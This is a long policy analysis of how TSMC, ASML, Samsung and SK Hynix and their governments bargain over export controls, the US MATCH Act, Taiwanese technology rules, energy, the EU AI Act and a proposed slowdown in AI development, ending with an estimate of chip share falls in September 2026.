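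Kung opposed the idea, warning that chip companies might move their research abroad if they could not use Taiwanese technology in foreign factories (Факти 2026, relaying Taiwan's Economic Daily News). This is an exit threat made by a minister on the industry's behalf, which is close to what Lindblom meant by structural power. But the threat isn't very credible in the short run, since TSMC would have to move thousands of researchers away from the factories where they test each new process. Kung may have been more worried about losing his own control over approvals.

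A stricter law might help TSMC in some negotiations. Lee Wen-chieh, an economist at National Chengchi University, argued in 2025 that the company was in a weaker position in its talks with foreign governments because Taiwan's government took no part in them. If the law forbade TSMC to move a process abroad, its managers could tell those governments that the decision was not theirs to make.

### Land, water and electricity

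TSMC needs the state's help more at home than abroad. The government runs the science parks where most of TSMC's factories are, and state companies supply their water and power.

TSMC usually gets the land it needs quickly. An industry source in 三立新聞網's *加碼對美投資！台積電擴建2奈米 產業人士曝「護國神山」5年計畫* (2026) said that the factory in Kaohsiung, a southern city, took only two years from announcement to mass production, thanks to help from across the government. TSMC had announced a factory there in 2021, for older chips, so the two years seem to start from its later switch to 2 nanometres. Organised opponents made a difference at Longtan, in the north, as they do in the theories of business power. Residents protested against losing their land to an expansion of the science park, and in October 2023 TSMC gave up its plan to build there.

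Farmers did worse than chipmakers in the 2021 drought. The government stopped irrigation on about 74,000 hectares of farmland and paid farmers compensation. Chip factories had to use less water but kept running.

The state also helps with staff and taxes. A 2021 law let companies and the government jointly fund new chip colleges at public universities. In January 2023 parliament passed tax credits of 25% on advanced research and 5% on equipment for advanced production. Few companies are large enough to qualify. A company must spend at least NT$6 billion a year and at least 6% of its sales on research, plus NT$10 billion on equipment for the equipment credit, according to *台版晶片法補貼門檻定案 2024年正式適用*.

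South Korea's 20% credit on equipment is four times as generous as Taiwan's. Taiwan's research credit covers only work done in Taiwan. TIPLO's *Taiwan Legislature adopts amendment to Statute for Industrial Innovation by three readings* notes that companies must also pay an effective tax rate of at least 12% for 2023 and, provisionally, 15% after that. These conditions give TSMC a reason to keep its laboratories in Taiwan without banning it from moving them.

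Electricity is the hardest of TSMC's needs to meet. The company used just under a tenth of Taiwan's power in 2023, and S&P Global Ratings projected in 2024 that its share could reach nearly a quarter by 2030. Taiwan imports almost all its energy, and in May 2025 it closed its last nuclear reactor. The governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) had long promised the closure, although industry groups had asked for it to be reconsidered.

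In a referendum that August, 74% of the votes cast were for restarting the reactor's plant, Maanshan, but there were fewer yes votes than the law requires. In November 2025 the economy ministry still accepted the state power company's finding that a restart was feasible. Demand from chip factories was one reason to reconsider a restart, and the support of several million voters was another.

TSMC has also lost on electricity prices. The government raised charges for large industrial users several times from 2022 while protecting households from most of the increase. In October 2024 TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, told investors that the company's power price in Taiwan had roughly doubled in a few years and would soon be the highest of any region where it had factories. By July 2026 the government also wanted large users to install their own generators and storage. Taiwan's dependence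 on TSMC does not always produce favours, since the government allowed the company's most important input to become more expensive. Officials may have judged, correctly, that a company with such high profits would pay the higher charges and stay in Taiwan.

### The silicon shield

Taiwan's government has a security reason to protect chipmaking, as well as jobs and tax revenue. According to the "silicon shield" argument, which the journalist Craig Addison made popular in 2000, chip production makes a Chinese attack on Taiwan less likely. China would lose chips that its own factories need, and the United States would have a strong economic reason to help defend the island. HK01 (2026) reports that a study commissioned in 2022 by the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American lobby group, estimated that the American economy would shrink by 11% if Taiwan's chips stopped coming. The group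 was asking for subsidies to build factories in the United States, so it had an interest in a high estimate.

David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, disputed the argument in 2023. He thought China's leaders would base a decision about war on political and military factors and give little weight to the loss of chips. HK01's commentary compares Taiwan to the man in a Chinese saying whose only crime is to carry a piece of jade, because owning something everyone wants also attracts pressure.

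The shield may be weakening. American rules that took effect in November 2026 generally limit Chinese designers of AI chips to older processes, such as 28 or 40 nanometres, when they use outside factories, according to trend's *TSMC setzt Aufträge für China-Chips aus*. China therefore has less to lose if TSMC stops producing. Each advanced factory that TSMC opens abroad also makes its customers a little less dependent on Taiwan.

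TSMC gains from having factories in several countries, partly because customers worried about a war might otherwise turn to Intel. The government would rather keep the world dependent on Taiwan, which is why ministers keep returning to N-1 and N-2 even though they can't agree on the details. But that same preference helps TSMC when it asks for land or electricity in Taiwan, so it doesn't need to threaten anyone.

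A pause that limited chip production would worry Taipei for the same reason. Ministers who believe in the shield would see a cut in TSMC's output as a risk to the island's defence, and they could object even if the company were fully compensated.

### A new crime for chip smugglers

On 12 October 2026 Kung told Bloomberg News that Taiwan would add AI servers and the most advanced chips to its list of controlled exports. Sending them to China without permission would then become a crime. The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China* reports that he linked the plan to commitments in the trade agreement with the United States but did not say when it would take effect.

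The existing controls for China cover 12 kinds of chipmaking equipment but not the chips themselves (公視新聞, 2026), so prosecutors have to charge suspected smugglers under other laws. In one such investigation, which led to nine indictments, Taiwanese authorities raided the Taipei offices of the American server maker Super Micro. Once the goods are on the control list, smugglers would face up to five years in prison and a fine of about US$92,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*.

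Lawmakers from the governing DPP want to go further, with a bill that would write the controls on chips, key materials and equipment into the Foreign Trade Act and cover goods that reach China through a third country. Penalties would include up to ten years in prison and fines of NT$5–10 million. The ministry said it respected the bill, but 聯合新聞網's *經部擴大管制晶片輸陸* (2026) reported that the ministry preferred to extend its own list, which it can do without parliament. At a hearing on 2 November, Lin Chin-fu, a law professor, said the current fines would hardly deter anyone when one smuggling case involved US$2.5 billion of servers.

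TSMC sent three people to that hearing, and none of them spoke. The Hsinchu science park, home to many chip companies, had received notice too late to pass on the companies' views, and the chairman apologised, according to 聯合新聞網's *綠委擬限制晶片、半導體材料及零組件出口至陸* (2026). TSMC said in November that it would comply with the new American rules where they applied, but it was not commenting on Taiwan's plan.

The proposal's origins don't suggest that TSMC was behind it either. Chung Chia-pin, the DPP lawmaker behind the bill, was already citing the trade agreement in July, and the smuggling cases gave the government an obvious reason to act. TSMC has little to lose from stricter rules on servers, because smugglers mostly divert finished machines that other companies built.

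TSMC has more at stake in how the law treats an exporter whose customer lies. In 2024 investigators found a chip made by TSMC in an AI processor from Huawei, the Chinese company under American sanctions, apparently after another Chinese firm, Sophgo, had ordered it. Several lawyers at the hearing wanted the bill to distinguish exporters who knew where their goods would end up from those whose buyers had deceived them, and said that companies often cannot trace a chip after selling it. A clause making that distinction would protect TSMC, but also every smaller exporter. If the ministry extends its own list instead, officials will settle much of the detail without a vote in parliament, and TSMC could give them its views in private.

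## How much leverage is left when Washington sets the terms?

The United States can stop ASML from selling a Dutch-built machine to a customer in China. It has similar power over South Korean memory and Taiwanese processors, because all three products depend on American technology, parts or buyers. A chip company can therefore persuade its own government to allow a sale and still have Washington block it.

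### How American rules reach foreign factories

A foreign product sold to China normally needs an American licence if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value. During Donald Trump's first term, the American content of an EUV machine bound for China fell below the threshold then in force, so Washington had to persuade the Dutch government to stop the sale, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a pro-Trump newsletter article by Amuse on X. But Washington sets the threshold, and in October 2023 it cut the figure to zero for some DUV machines, so that a single controlled American part was enough to require a licence.

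The foreign direct product rule can apply to a product with no American parts if a company makes it with American technology or software, or in a plant whose main equipment was made with that technology. The second condition is where the product is going or who will use it. If a product meets both conditions, the seller needs an American licence, even if the product never enters the United States. Advanced chip factories all use American tools or software, so an advanced chip will usually meet the first condition.

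In 2020 this rule forced TSMC to stop supplying Huawei, one of its largest customers, which had provided about 14% of TSMC's sales in 2019. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei in May and made its last shipments in September. Since December 2024 the rule has also covered HBM that Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea for buyers in China.

Washington can also control one essential component instead of the whole machine. For example, it could let ASML's light sources leave San Diego only if the company does not put them in machines for China. American citizens already need permission to help produce advanced chips in China, wherever their employer is based.

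A company that breaks these rules risks fines and the loss of American parts and software. It may also lose American customers, who matter most to TSMC because North America provided about three-quarters of its sales in 2025.

Tariffs make imports more expensive, which can push foreign companies to build in the United States even though American importers pay the tax. In August 2025 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on chips and offered to exempt companies building factories there. He could impose the tariff under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president tax imports on national security grounds. The Supreme Court struck down his tariffs on whole countries in February 2026, but those rested on a different law.

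Of the three demands below, the one on ASML comes mainly from Congress and the others came from the Trump administration.

| | ASML | Samsung and SK Hynix | TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What did Washington ask?** | Stop most DUV sales and servicing in China | Stop expanding and upgrading factories in China | Move more production to the United States |
| **What did the firm want?** | To keep its Chinese customers | Permanent permission to import equipment | Low tariffs and its newest processes in Taiwan |
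| **What did its government do?** | Lobbied against the bill, then rejected it | Negotiated over the permits | Agreed to investment but refused a 40% shift |
| **Who bears the cost?** | ASML, if the bill passes | The two companies | TSMC, with loan guarantees from the state |

### The limits ASML has already accepted

Dutch governments have restricted ASML's sales to China in stages since 2019, each time under American pressure. They first withheld permission to export EUV machines, after the American secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, raised the matter with the prime minister, Mark Rutte. In 2023 they began requiring licences for the more advanced DUV machines. That October the United States restricted two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, because they contained American parts, so ASML had to deal with two licensing authorities. The Dutch government regained control of those licences in September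 2024 by accepting Washington's restrictions and copying the American wording into its own rules, as tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova* reported. The trade minister, Reinette Klever, said she had acted for Dutch security.

No Dutch cabinet has announced compensation to ASML for lost sales. The terms of Project Beethoven did not mention lost exports. ASML would also have had trouble showing a loss. Chinese companies bought so many of the machines they could still get that their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

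### What the MATCH Act would do

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would close much of that remaining market. Members of both parties introduced it in the House of Representatives on 2 April 2026, and a Senate version followed. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* says the bill aims to stop China from buying tools from allied countries that American companies are barred from selling. It says these sales put the American companies at a disadvantage. The bill targets Japan's Nikon and Canon as well as ASML.

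The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would give officials 60 days to list the equipment and factories it covers. The list would have to include every DUV immersion machine, which puts water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. Diplomats would meanwhile ask allies to adopt the same controls. If an ally did not do so within 150 days, the United States would have to impose its own controls, though officials could extend the deadline once by up to 90 days.

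The bill claims authority over any foreign product containing a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. ASML's machines contain many chips, so the bill would still cover them if ASML removed the American parts.

The servicing ban may hurt ASML's Chinese customers more than the sales ban. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), but without maintenance their share of usable chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. Under the bill, servicing includes remote software updates, training and troubleshooting by telephone.

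The ban could also help China learn to do without ASML. A lithography specialist who writes under a pseudonym told Hindustan Times that a Chinese company, Shanghai Aishengna, would probably take over the machines. It could hire ASML's local staff and take machines apart to study them.

On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a slower version. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) extends the deadline to 240 days, plus a possible 60. It also replaces a flat refusal of licences with a "presumption of denial", which leaves room for exceptions. If an ally adopted matching controls, the United States could lift its own, but it would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had become too lenient. The Netherlands could therefore keep making its own licensing decisions as long as Washington considered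 them strict enough.

The committee approved the extra time two months before the Dutch trade minister went to Washington to argue against the bill, so his visit cannot explain the concession, though it is the sort a weaker government might win. The Senate version kept the 150 days, according to Amuse on X.

### What ASML could lose

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%, IO+ reported. Based on 2025 sales, the lost revenue would be roughly €5 billion a year. The figures probably include lost machine sales, because service and upgrades worldwide bring in little more than a quarter of ASML's sales, and China is unlikely to account for half of that.

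IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives a higher estimate, with up to US$9 billion of sales at risk. That would be close to all of ASML's sales in China, which made up 19% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. ASML could probably sell some of the machines to chipmakers in other countries, which want more capacity, but it couldn't do the same with service contracts for machines already in China.

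Complying would also expose ASML to Chinese law, which can punish companies for obeying foreign sanctions. China can hurt European industry in other ways too. In 2025 it blocked exports of chips made by Nexperia, a Dutch-based company, and carmakers around the world ran short within weeks.

### Joining the alliance while fighting the bill

The Dutch government already opposed the bill in May and wanted to keep judging licences case by case, according to IO+'s *Government clashes with U.S. over strict ASML export rules* (2026). In June the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, took that argument to Washington. On the same trip he signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that coordinates chip and AI supply chains to reduce dependence on China.

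Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* that the Dutch cabinet hoped looking like a reliable partner would persuade Congress that the existing export limits were enough. The Netherlands had attended the launch of the pact, Pax Silica, in December 2025 but had waited to join alongside the European Commission. Joining gave Washington something it wanted, but the bill was still pending in Congress.

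In November the Dutch foreign ministry formally rejected the act, calling its reach over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). On 30 November Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of European trade ministers, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), citing Politico. Germany had its own stake because two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. France's trade minister said the EU would respond if the law hurt European companies but did not say how, as The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales* noted.

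Dutch member of parliament Nicole Maes called the act "disastrous for ASML, and therefore also for the Dutch economy". Maes treats harm to the company as harm to the country, which is how structural power works in Lindblom's theory.

But the rejection isn't clear proof of ASML's leverage. The government accepted three rounds of limits and resisted the fourth, which would be the most expensive for the company. The fourth would also be the first to set a deadline for the Netherlands in American law, and a Dutch cabinet might have objected to that even if ASML had been a small firm. The Netherlands has also suffered little for its opposition so far. A much harder test would come if the law passed and ministers had to decide whether to let ASML defy it.

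### Where the bill stands

By early December 2026 the MATCH Act had not become law. Lawmakers wanted to add it and other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. In July the Senate's draft seemed likely to include it, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). By August the chip bills faced White House opposition, Semafor reported.

Support grew for adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both backed the move, though lawmakers were still revising the wording. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support too (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

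The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. If Congress leaves this bill out of the defence bill and doesn't pass it separately, it will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The Netherlands has benefited from the disagreement in Washington. The Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. By May 2026, American officials had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, though none had shipped. Washington can't easily tell ASML to give up Chinese customers on security grounds while it approves sales of AI chips to China.

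### Samsung and SK Hynix: from standing permission to yearly approval

Samsung makes flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, in the Chinese city of Xi'an. SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. By most estimates, Xi'an supplies more than 30% of Samsung's flash memory and Wuxi more than 30% of SK Hynix's DRAM. Neither company could replace that output quickly.

When the United States restricted chipmaking equipment for China in October 2022, it exempted these factories for a year. In October 2023 it made them "validated end users", which let them import approved American equipment without individual licences and with no end date.

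On 29 August 2025, four days after President Lee Jae Myung met Trump at the White House, the US Commerce Department announced it would withdraw this status at the end of the year, saying the arrangement had put American companies at a disadvantage. The department intended to license what the factories needed to keep running, but nothing that would expand their capacity or upgrade their technology. It expected the change to produce about 1,000 extra licence applications a year.

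The companies wanted to keep the standing permission. Seoul's industry ministry stressed to Washington how much the global memory supply depended on stable production, but Seoul did not threaten to retaliate. In late December the United States approved a year's worth of equipment imports for each company instead of requiring a licence for each shipment. TSMC also lost its standing permission for its factory in Nanjing and received a yearly licence.

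South Korea therefore won an easier procedure but did not regain the permanent permission its companies had lost. The approvals covered only 2026, so Samsung and SK Hynix have to ask again each year. The companies bear the risk, because a memory factory that cannot upgrade becomes less competitive every year and they cannot move the factories to South Korea.

In this unusual form of the obsolescing bargain, the United States rather than the host country gained power over the finished factories, because they cannot run for long without American equipment.

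Seoul also had interests to protect beyond the Chinese factories. In the same months it was negotiating over tariffs and a US$350 billion investment package. That November Washington promised South Korea chip tariffs no worse than those on any country whose chip trade was at least as large, which in practice meant Taiwan. The promise mattered more to the industry as a whole than permission to modernise the Xi'an factory, and it shows why a government may choose not to use its influence on one dispute.

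Even Congress's tougher approach partly spares the Korean plants. As introduced, the MATCH Act exempts existing factories in China whose owners are headquartered outside China and the other countries it targets. ASML could keep servicing SK Hynix's machines in Wuxi while ending service for a Chinese competitor.

### TSMC: a larger promise and a refusal

Washington wants TSMC to build factories, which is easier for the company to accept than an order to stop selling. In May 2020 TSMC announced a US$12 billion factory in Arizona. It raised the planned investment to US$40 billion in 2022, US$65 billion in 2024 and US$165 billion in March 2025, then added US$100 billion in July 2026, for a total of US$265 billion.

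TSMC had commercial reasons to expand near its largest customers, and the Commerce Department awarded it up to US$6.6 billion in grants in 2024. But TSMC announced its 2025 increase in US investment at the White House after Trump threatened tariffs on Taiwanese chips. The pressure probably made the expansion larger or faster, though nobody outside the company can say by how much.

Taiwan and the United States reached a trade deal on 15 January 2026. Taiwanese companies promised at least US$250 billion of direct investment in the United States, and Taiwan's government promised credit guarantees for another US$250 billion. Washington cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the investment total included the US$100 billion TSMC had promised in 2025, so the deal's total overlaps with TSMC's US$265 billion.

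The deal also linked chip tariffs to construction. While a Taiwanese company is building a plant in the United States, it can import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity free of any Section 232 tariff. Once the plant is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times. If TSMC plans a plant for 20,000 wafers a month, for example, it can import up to 50,000 a month during construction and 30,000 after the plant opens. With the plant making its own 20,000, American buyers can still get 50,000 wafers' worth of chips a month without tariffs, but 20,000 of those are now made in the United States.

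Lutnick wanted much more, saying the aim was to move 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain and production to the United States. He warned that companies that did not build there could face 100% tariffs. Cheng Li-chiun, the vice-premier who led Taiwan's negotiators, said in February that she had told American officials the 40% target was impossible. She argued that an industry built over decades could not simply relocate. The two governments still signed the full trade agreement a few days later.

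Taipei's refusal was believable because TSMC could not have quickly delivered what Washington was asking for at any price. The refusal also suited TSMC, which wanted to keep its newest processes in Taiwan. TSMC had already planned to put about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips in Arizona under the US$165 billion programme, but the 40% target covered the whole industry, including suppliers and older factories.

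TSMC bears most of the cost. It has told investors that its new foreign factories would lower its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and by three to four later, which it can afford with a margin of 66%. Taiwan's government would lose money on the loan guarantees only if borrowers failed to repay, but it has also accepted that Taiwan's largest customer will depend a little less on the island.

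The deal also weakens Taipei's power to stop TSMC from building factories in Arizona. Taiwan has now promised the investment in an international agreement, and the economics ministry could break that agreement by refusing a factory there.

The Supreme Court's ruling removed the legal basis for the general 15% rate soon after the signing. Taiwan kept to the agreement anyway, and its economy minister cited Taiwan's commitments under it when he announced controls on AI servers in October. Washington could still impose tariffs on chips under Section 232, and Taiwan depends on American weapons whatever the tariff rate is.

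### What Washington's position would mean for a pause

If the United States backed a pause that limited AI chip production, any of the four companies would find it very hard to block the pause through its home government. Washington could withhold parts for new EUV machines, such as light sources, and require licences for foreign sales of advanced processors and HBM. ASML would still lack the light sources even if it persuaded The Hague to object, and Seoul's support would not secure next year's equipment for SK Hynix's Wuxi plant.

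But that support would have to last. The MATCH Act shows that a committee majority in Congress isn't enough when the White House disagrees, and that allies can use the delay to organise. The chip companies would also have strong allies in the United States. Export law can stop TSMC's chips from reaching China, but a worldwide limit would have to restrict what Nvidia and American AI developers buy at home, which would need other laws. Nvidia's success with the H200 suggests that the companies would do better to fight a pause in Washington than in Taipei or Seoul.

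The home governments could make a pause easier to enforce, because their officials can inspect factories and customs records that Americans cannot easily see. They could offer this cooperation in exchange for a delay or money. They would also have more reason to bargain than they did over the earlier China limits, when ASML made up for lost sales by selling other machines.

If Washington opposed a pause, the home governments would still have the legal power to join one. The Netherlands can refuse export licences for EUV machines, and no American rule can force ASML to ship them. But the United States could impose tariffs or withhold parts. Taiwan would be in the weakest position because it relies on American military support. South Korea relies on it too, while the Netherlands could turn to the EU for help.

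The recent refusals do not show that these governments would take that risk. When The Hague rejected the MATCH Act and Taipei rejected the 40% target, each was defending its most valuable company. A government that joined a pause against American wishes would probably have to defy its own chip industry too, and none of the three did both in these disputes.

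## What have the firms and their governments done about AI rules and calls for a slower pace?

AI laws mostly bind the companies that develop or use AI models, so they affect the four chip companies only indirectly. Even so, ASML publicly joined other European companies in July 2025 in asking the EU to delay its AI Act. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, called for slower AI development. His proposal concerned the chip companies more directly, because their sales depend on how much computing power AI companies buy.

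### ASML and the delay to the AI Act

The AI Act takes effect in stages. Its duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, were due to start in August 2025. Duties for many high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were to follow a year later.

On 3 July 2025, 46 executives asked the European Commission to postpone both sets of duties by two years and simplify the rules, according to The Sun's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*. They argued that complex regulation put "Europe's AI ambitions at risk". According to *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025), the signatories included the chief executive of ASML and the heads of Siemens, Philips and the French AI developer Mistral.

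The Commission did not agree to a general grace period that summer, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. But a year later the EU adopted a shorter delay. The rules for high-risk systems will now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Software that screens job applicants therefore got 16 extra months instead of 24. The duties for general-purpose models had started on time.

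ASML and the other signatories joined the campaign to pause the AI Act late, so the Commission's initial refusal and later change of course do not necessarily show that it gave in to them. Until then, large American technology companies had done most of the lobbying, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. US Vice-President JD Vance had attacked the EU's "excessive" regulation in February. Poland proposed a pause at a meeting of EU ministers on 5 June, and the Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years, as IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reported.

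In June, before ASML signed the letter, the Commission had already said it was open to pausing the law if the tools companies needed to comply were not ready in time, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). It might have acted for that reason without the letter. Even proof that the letter worked would not show which of the 46 signatures mattered. Showing that ASML changed the outcome would require more specific evidence, such as a clause that matched a request only ASML had made.

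The letter is also weak evidence of how ASML would respond to a pause in frontier AI. The AI Act requires companies to test and document their systems, but it does not limit how many chips anyone can buy. ASML could think the law is badly timed for European industry and still accept a limit on training, or it could oppose that limit for another reason, such as lost sales of EUV machines.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, does not restrict chip sales either. It mainly regulates AI-generated content, the use of AI in sensitive areas such as health care, and safety at companies that develop the largest models. Samsung has an interest in the law because it builds AI features into its phones, and SK Telecom, a sister company of SK Hynix, has one because it develops language models. Their interests as AI companies may differ from those of a memory maker facing a limit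 on HBM.

### Money in developers and data centres

Two months after the letter, ASML invested about €1.3 billion in the AI developer Mistral and became its largest shareholder, according to dpa-AFX's *Paris und Den Haag wollen Europa zum 'Techriesen' machen*. That equals about two weeks of ASML's 2025 sales.

A pause might not hurt Mistral. Its models are less capable than the best American ones, so a limit that stopped only the leaders could help it catch up, though a lower limit would stop Mistral too. ASML's stake in Mistral gives it a reason to care where states set the limit, but its machine sales give it a much stronger reason to care whether the limit covers chips.

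SK has a larger and more direct interest in AI services. SK Group and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, are building a data centre in Ulsan, in southeastern South Korea, at an estimated cost of 7 trillion won (US$5.2 billion). It should open in the second half of 2027, and its planned capacity has grown to nearly 900 megawatts, according to The Korea Times' *SK chairman calls for sustainable AI biz model amid investment boom* (2026).

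Chey Tae-won, SK's chairman, described the project at a company forum in Ulsan on 11 September and named speed, scale and safety as the pillars of SK's AI strategy. He spoke a day before Amodei published his proposal, so he was not responding to it. His main concern was financial, and he warned that AI investment could become a bubble if it did not pay for itself.

The Korea Times' *SK chairman calls for AI expansion beyond chips into models, services* reported that in November Chey told the heads of SK's companies to redefine their businesses as AI companies and expand into models and services. If they do, a pause would affect more of SK's business than HBM. A limit on training could leave the Ulsan data centre open but would make it harder for SK to develop better models of its own.

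SK also has a stake in Anthropic through SK Telecom, which announced a US$100 million investment in August 2023. Later funding rounds have diluted the stake, and it is tiny compared with SK Hynix's memory business. In October 2025, Samsung and SK signed letters of intent to supply memory for Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme. They would gain from OpenAI's growth through orders rather than ownership.

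### What Amodei asked for

Amodei published his proposal on 12 September 2026. He wanted developers to improve their most advanced models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, but he did not ask for a halt, as 권 (2026) explained in *앤스로픽이 던진 'AI 브레이크'…삼성·SK HBM 수요 흔드나*. He was particularly worried that AI systems would help to build their successors faster than people could check the results.

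The plan had three steps. Outside evaluators would monitor development continuously, the main developers would agree on common safety standards, and governments would then extend the agreement to other countries, including China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported the idea the same day. The first two steps would not need approval from any of the chip companies' home governments.

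Amodei also wanted the United States to tighten its controls on advanced chips for China and stop Chinese laboratories from copying the abilities of American models, according to *AI CEO들 "속도조절" 외치는데…반도체 현장은 "물량 더 달라"* (박, 2026). If tighter controls covered more equipment, ASML would lose customers, but Samsung and SK Hynix might gain because their Chinese competitor CXMT would find it harder to expand.

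### How far did the shares fall?

Investors sold chip shares when Asian markets opened on Monday. Samsung closed 4.05% lower and SK Hynix 6.35% lower, according to 성 (2026), in *코스피 '6700선' 붕괴⋯AI 속도조절론·美 금리 '겹악재'*. TSMC lost 1.24%, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電下挫30元拉低台股322點跌破月線 富邦金領軍金融股逆勢抗跌*.

Some of this would probably have happened without Amodei. To estimate the effect of one piece of news on a share, economists calculate an abnormal return:

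*abnormal return = actual return − expected return*

The expected return is how much the share price would probably have changed without the news. A simple estimate is the change in the national stock index. Samsung fell 4.05% that day and South Korea's index, the Kospi, fell 3.26%, so Samsung's abnormal return was −0.79 percentage points. SK Hynix's was −3.09. Taiwan's index, the Taiex, fell 0.7%, which makes TSMC's abnormal return −0.54.

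On this measure Samsung barely reacted, but Samsung and SK Hynix are so large that their own losses pulled down the index, so the measure understates how much worse they did than the rest of the market. If each made up a quarter of the Kospi (their combined share was close to half that autumn), their average fall of 5.2% would account for 2.6 points of the index's decline. The other half of the market would account for the remaining 0.66 points, which means those companies fell by about 1.3% on average. Samsung would then have done 2.7 points worse than them, and SK Hynix 5.0 points worse.

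TSMC causes the same problem in Taiwan, where it accounts for more than 40% of the market's value, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares end lower but fall limited as tech stocks rally late*. Assuming a share of 40%, the rest of the market fell by about 0.3%, and TSMC did 0.9 percentage points worse than the rest.

Another option is to compare the companies with Japan's broad Topix index, which contains none of them. It rose 0.7% that day, according to Dow Jones Newswires' *MÄRKTE ASIEN/Uneinheitlich* (2026).

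| 14 September 2026 | Samsung | SK Hynix | TSMC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Change in share price (%) | −4.1 | −6.4 | −1.2 |
| Compared with the home index (points) | −0.8 | −3.1 | −0.5 |
| Compared with the rest of the home market (points, estimate) | −2.7 | −5.0 | −0.9 |
| Compared with Topix (points) | −4.8 | −7.1 | −1.9 |

The third row is probably the best guide, since Japanese and Korean shares differ in many ways unrelated to AI. But Kioxia, a Japanese memory maker, fell 6.4%, almost exactly as much as SK Hynix, so investors seem to have been worried about memory in general rather than about South Korea.

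A full study would also use several months of earlier prices to estimate how strongly each share normally moves with the market. If SK Hynix usually moved 1.5 times as much as other Korean shares, a 1.3% fall in those shares would predict a fall of about 2% for SK Hynix. Its abnormal return would then be about −4.4 percentage points instead of −5.0.

### Interest rates, oil and OpenAI

A better benchmark can't separate the effect of Amodei's proposal from that of other news that hurt chip shares on the same day. American inflation figures had come out on Friday, after the Korean market closed. They raised the odds from about 60% to 87% that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, would increase interest rates that week. Higher rates make data centres more expensive to finance and reduce what investors will pay for profits far in the future.

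Oil prices were rising too, and OpenAI had postponed its stock market listing over safety concerns. Lee Kyung-min, an analyst at Daishin Securities, said the calls for slower AI development had made investors more pessimistic about chips. He thought interest rates and tension in the Middle East explained the falls in other industries.

The timing supports his view. American investors already had the inflation figures on Friday, yet the main American index of chip shares rose 1.81% that day, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI疑慮衝擊電子權值股！台股開低一度急殺近690點 跌破46K及月線*. On Monday, after the weekend's news, the index fell nearly 6%, as 張 (2026) reported in *科技巨擘籲放緩發展AI！ 美股費半重挫近6%、台積電ADR跌3.52％*. But the interest rate on ten-year American government bonds also briefly passed 5% on Monday, so the weekend's news may not explain the whole fall.

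The best clue to how Anthropic's AI warning affected chip stocks may come from Sunday, when the stock exchanges were closed. Traders can bet on SK Hynix's share price at any hour on Hyperliquid, a blockchain-based platform. Its SK Hynix contracts had fallen roughly 2.5% by early Sunday afternoon in Singapore, according to Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama (2026), in *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact*. Traders already knew the inflation figures by then. But such a small market is not very reliable, and the traders may also have been reacting to OpenAI's postponed listing.

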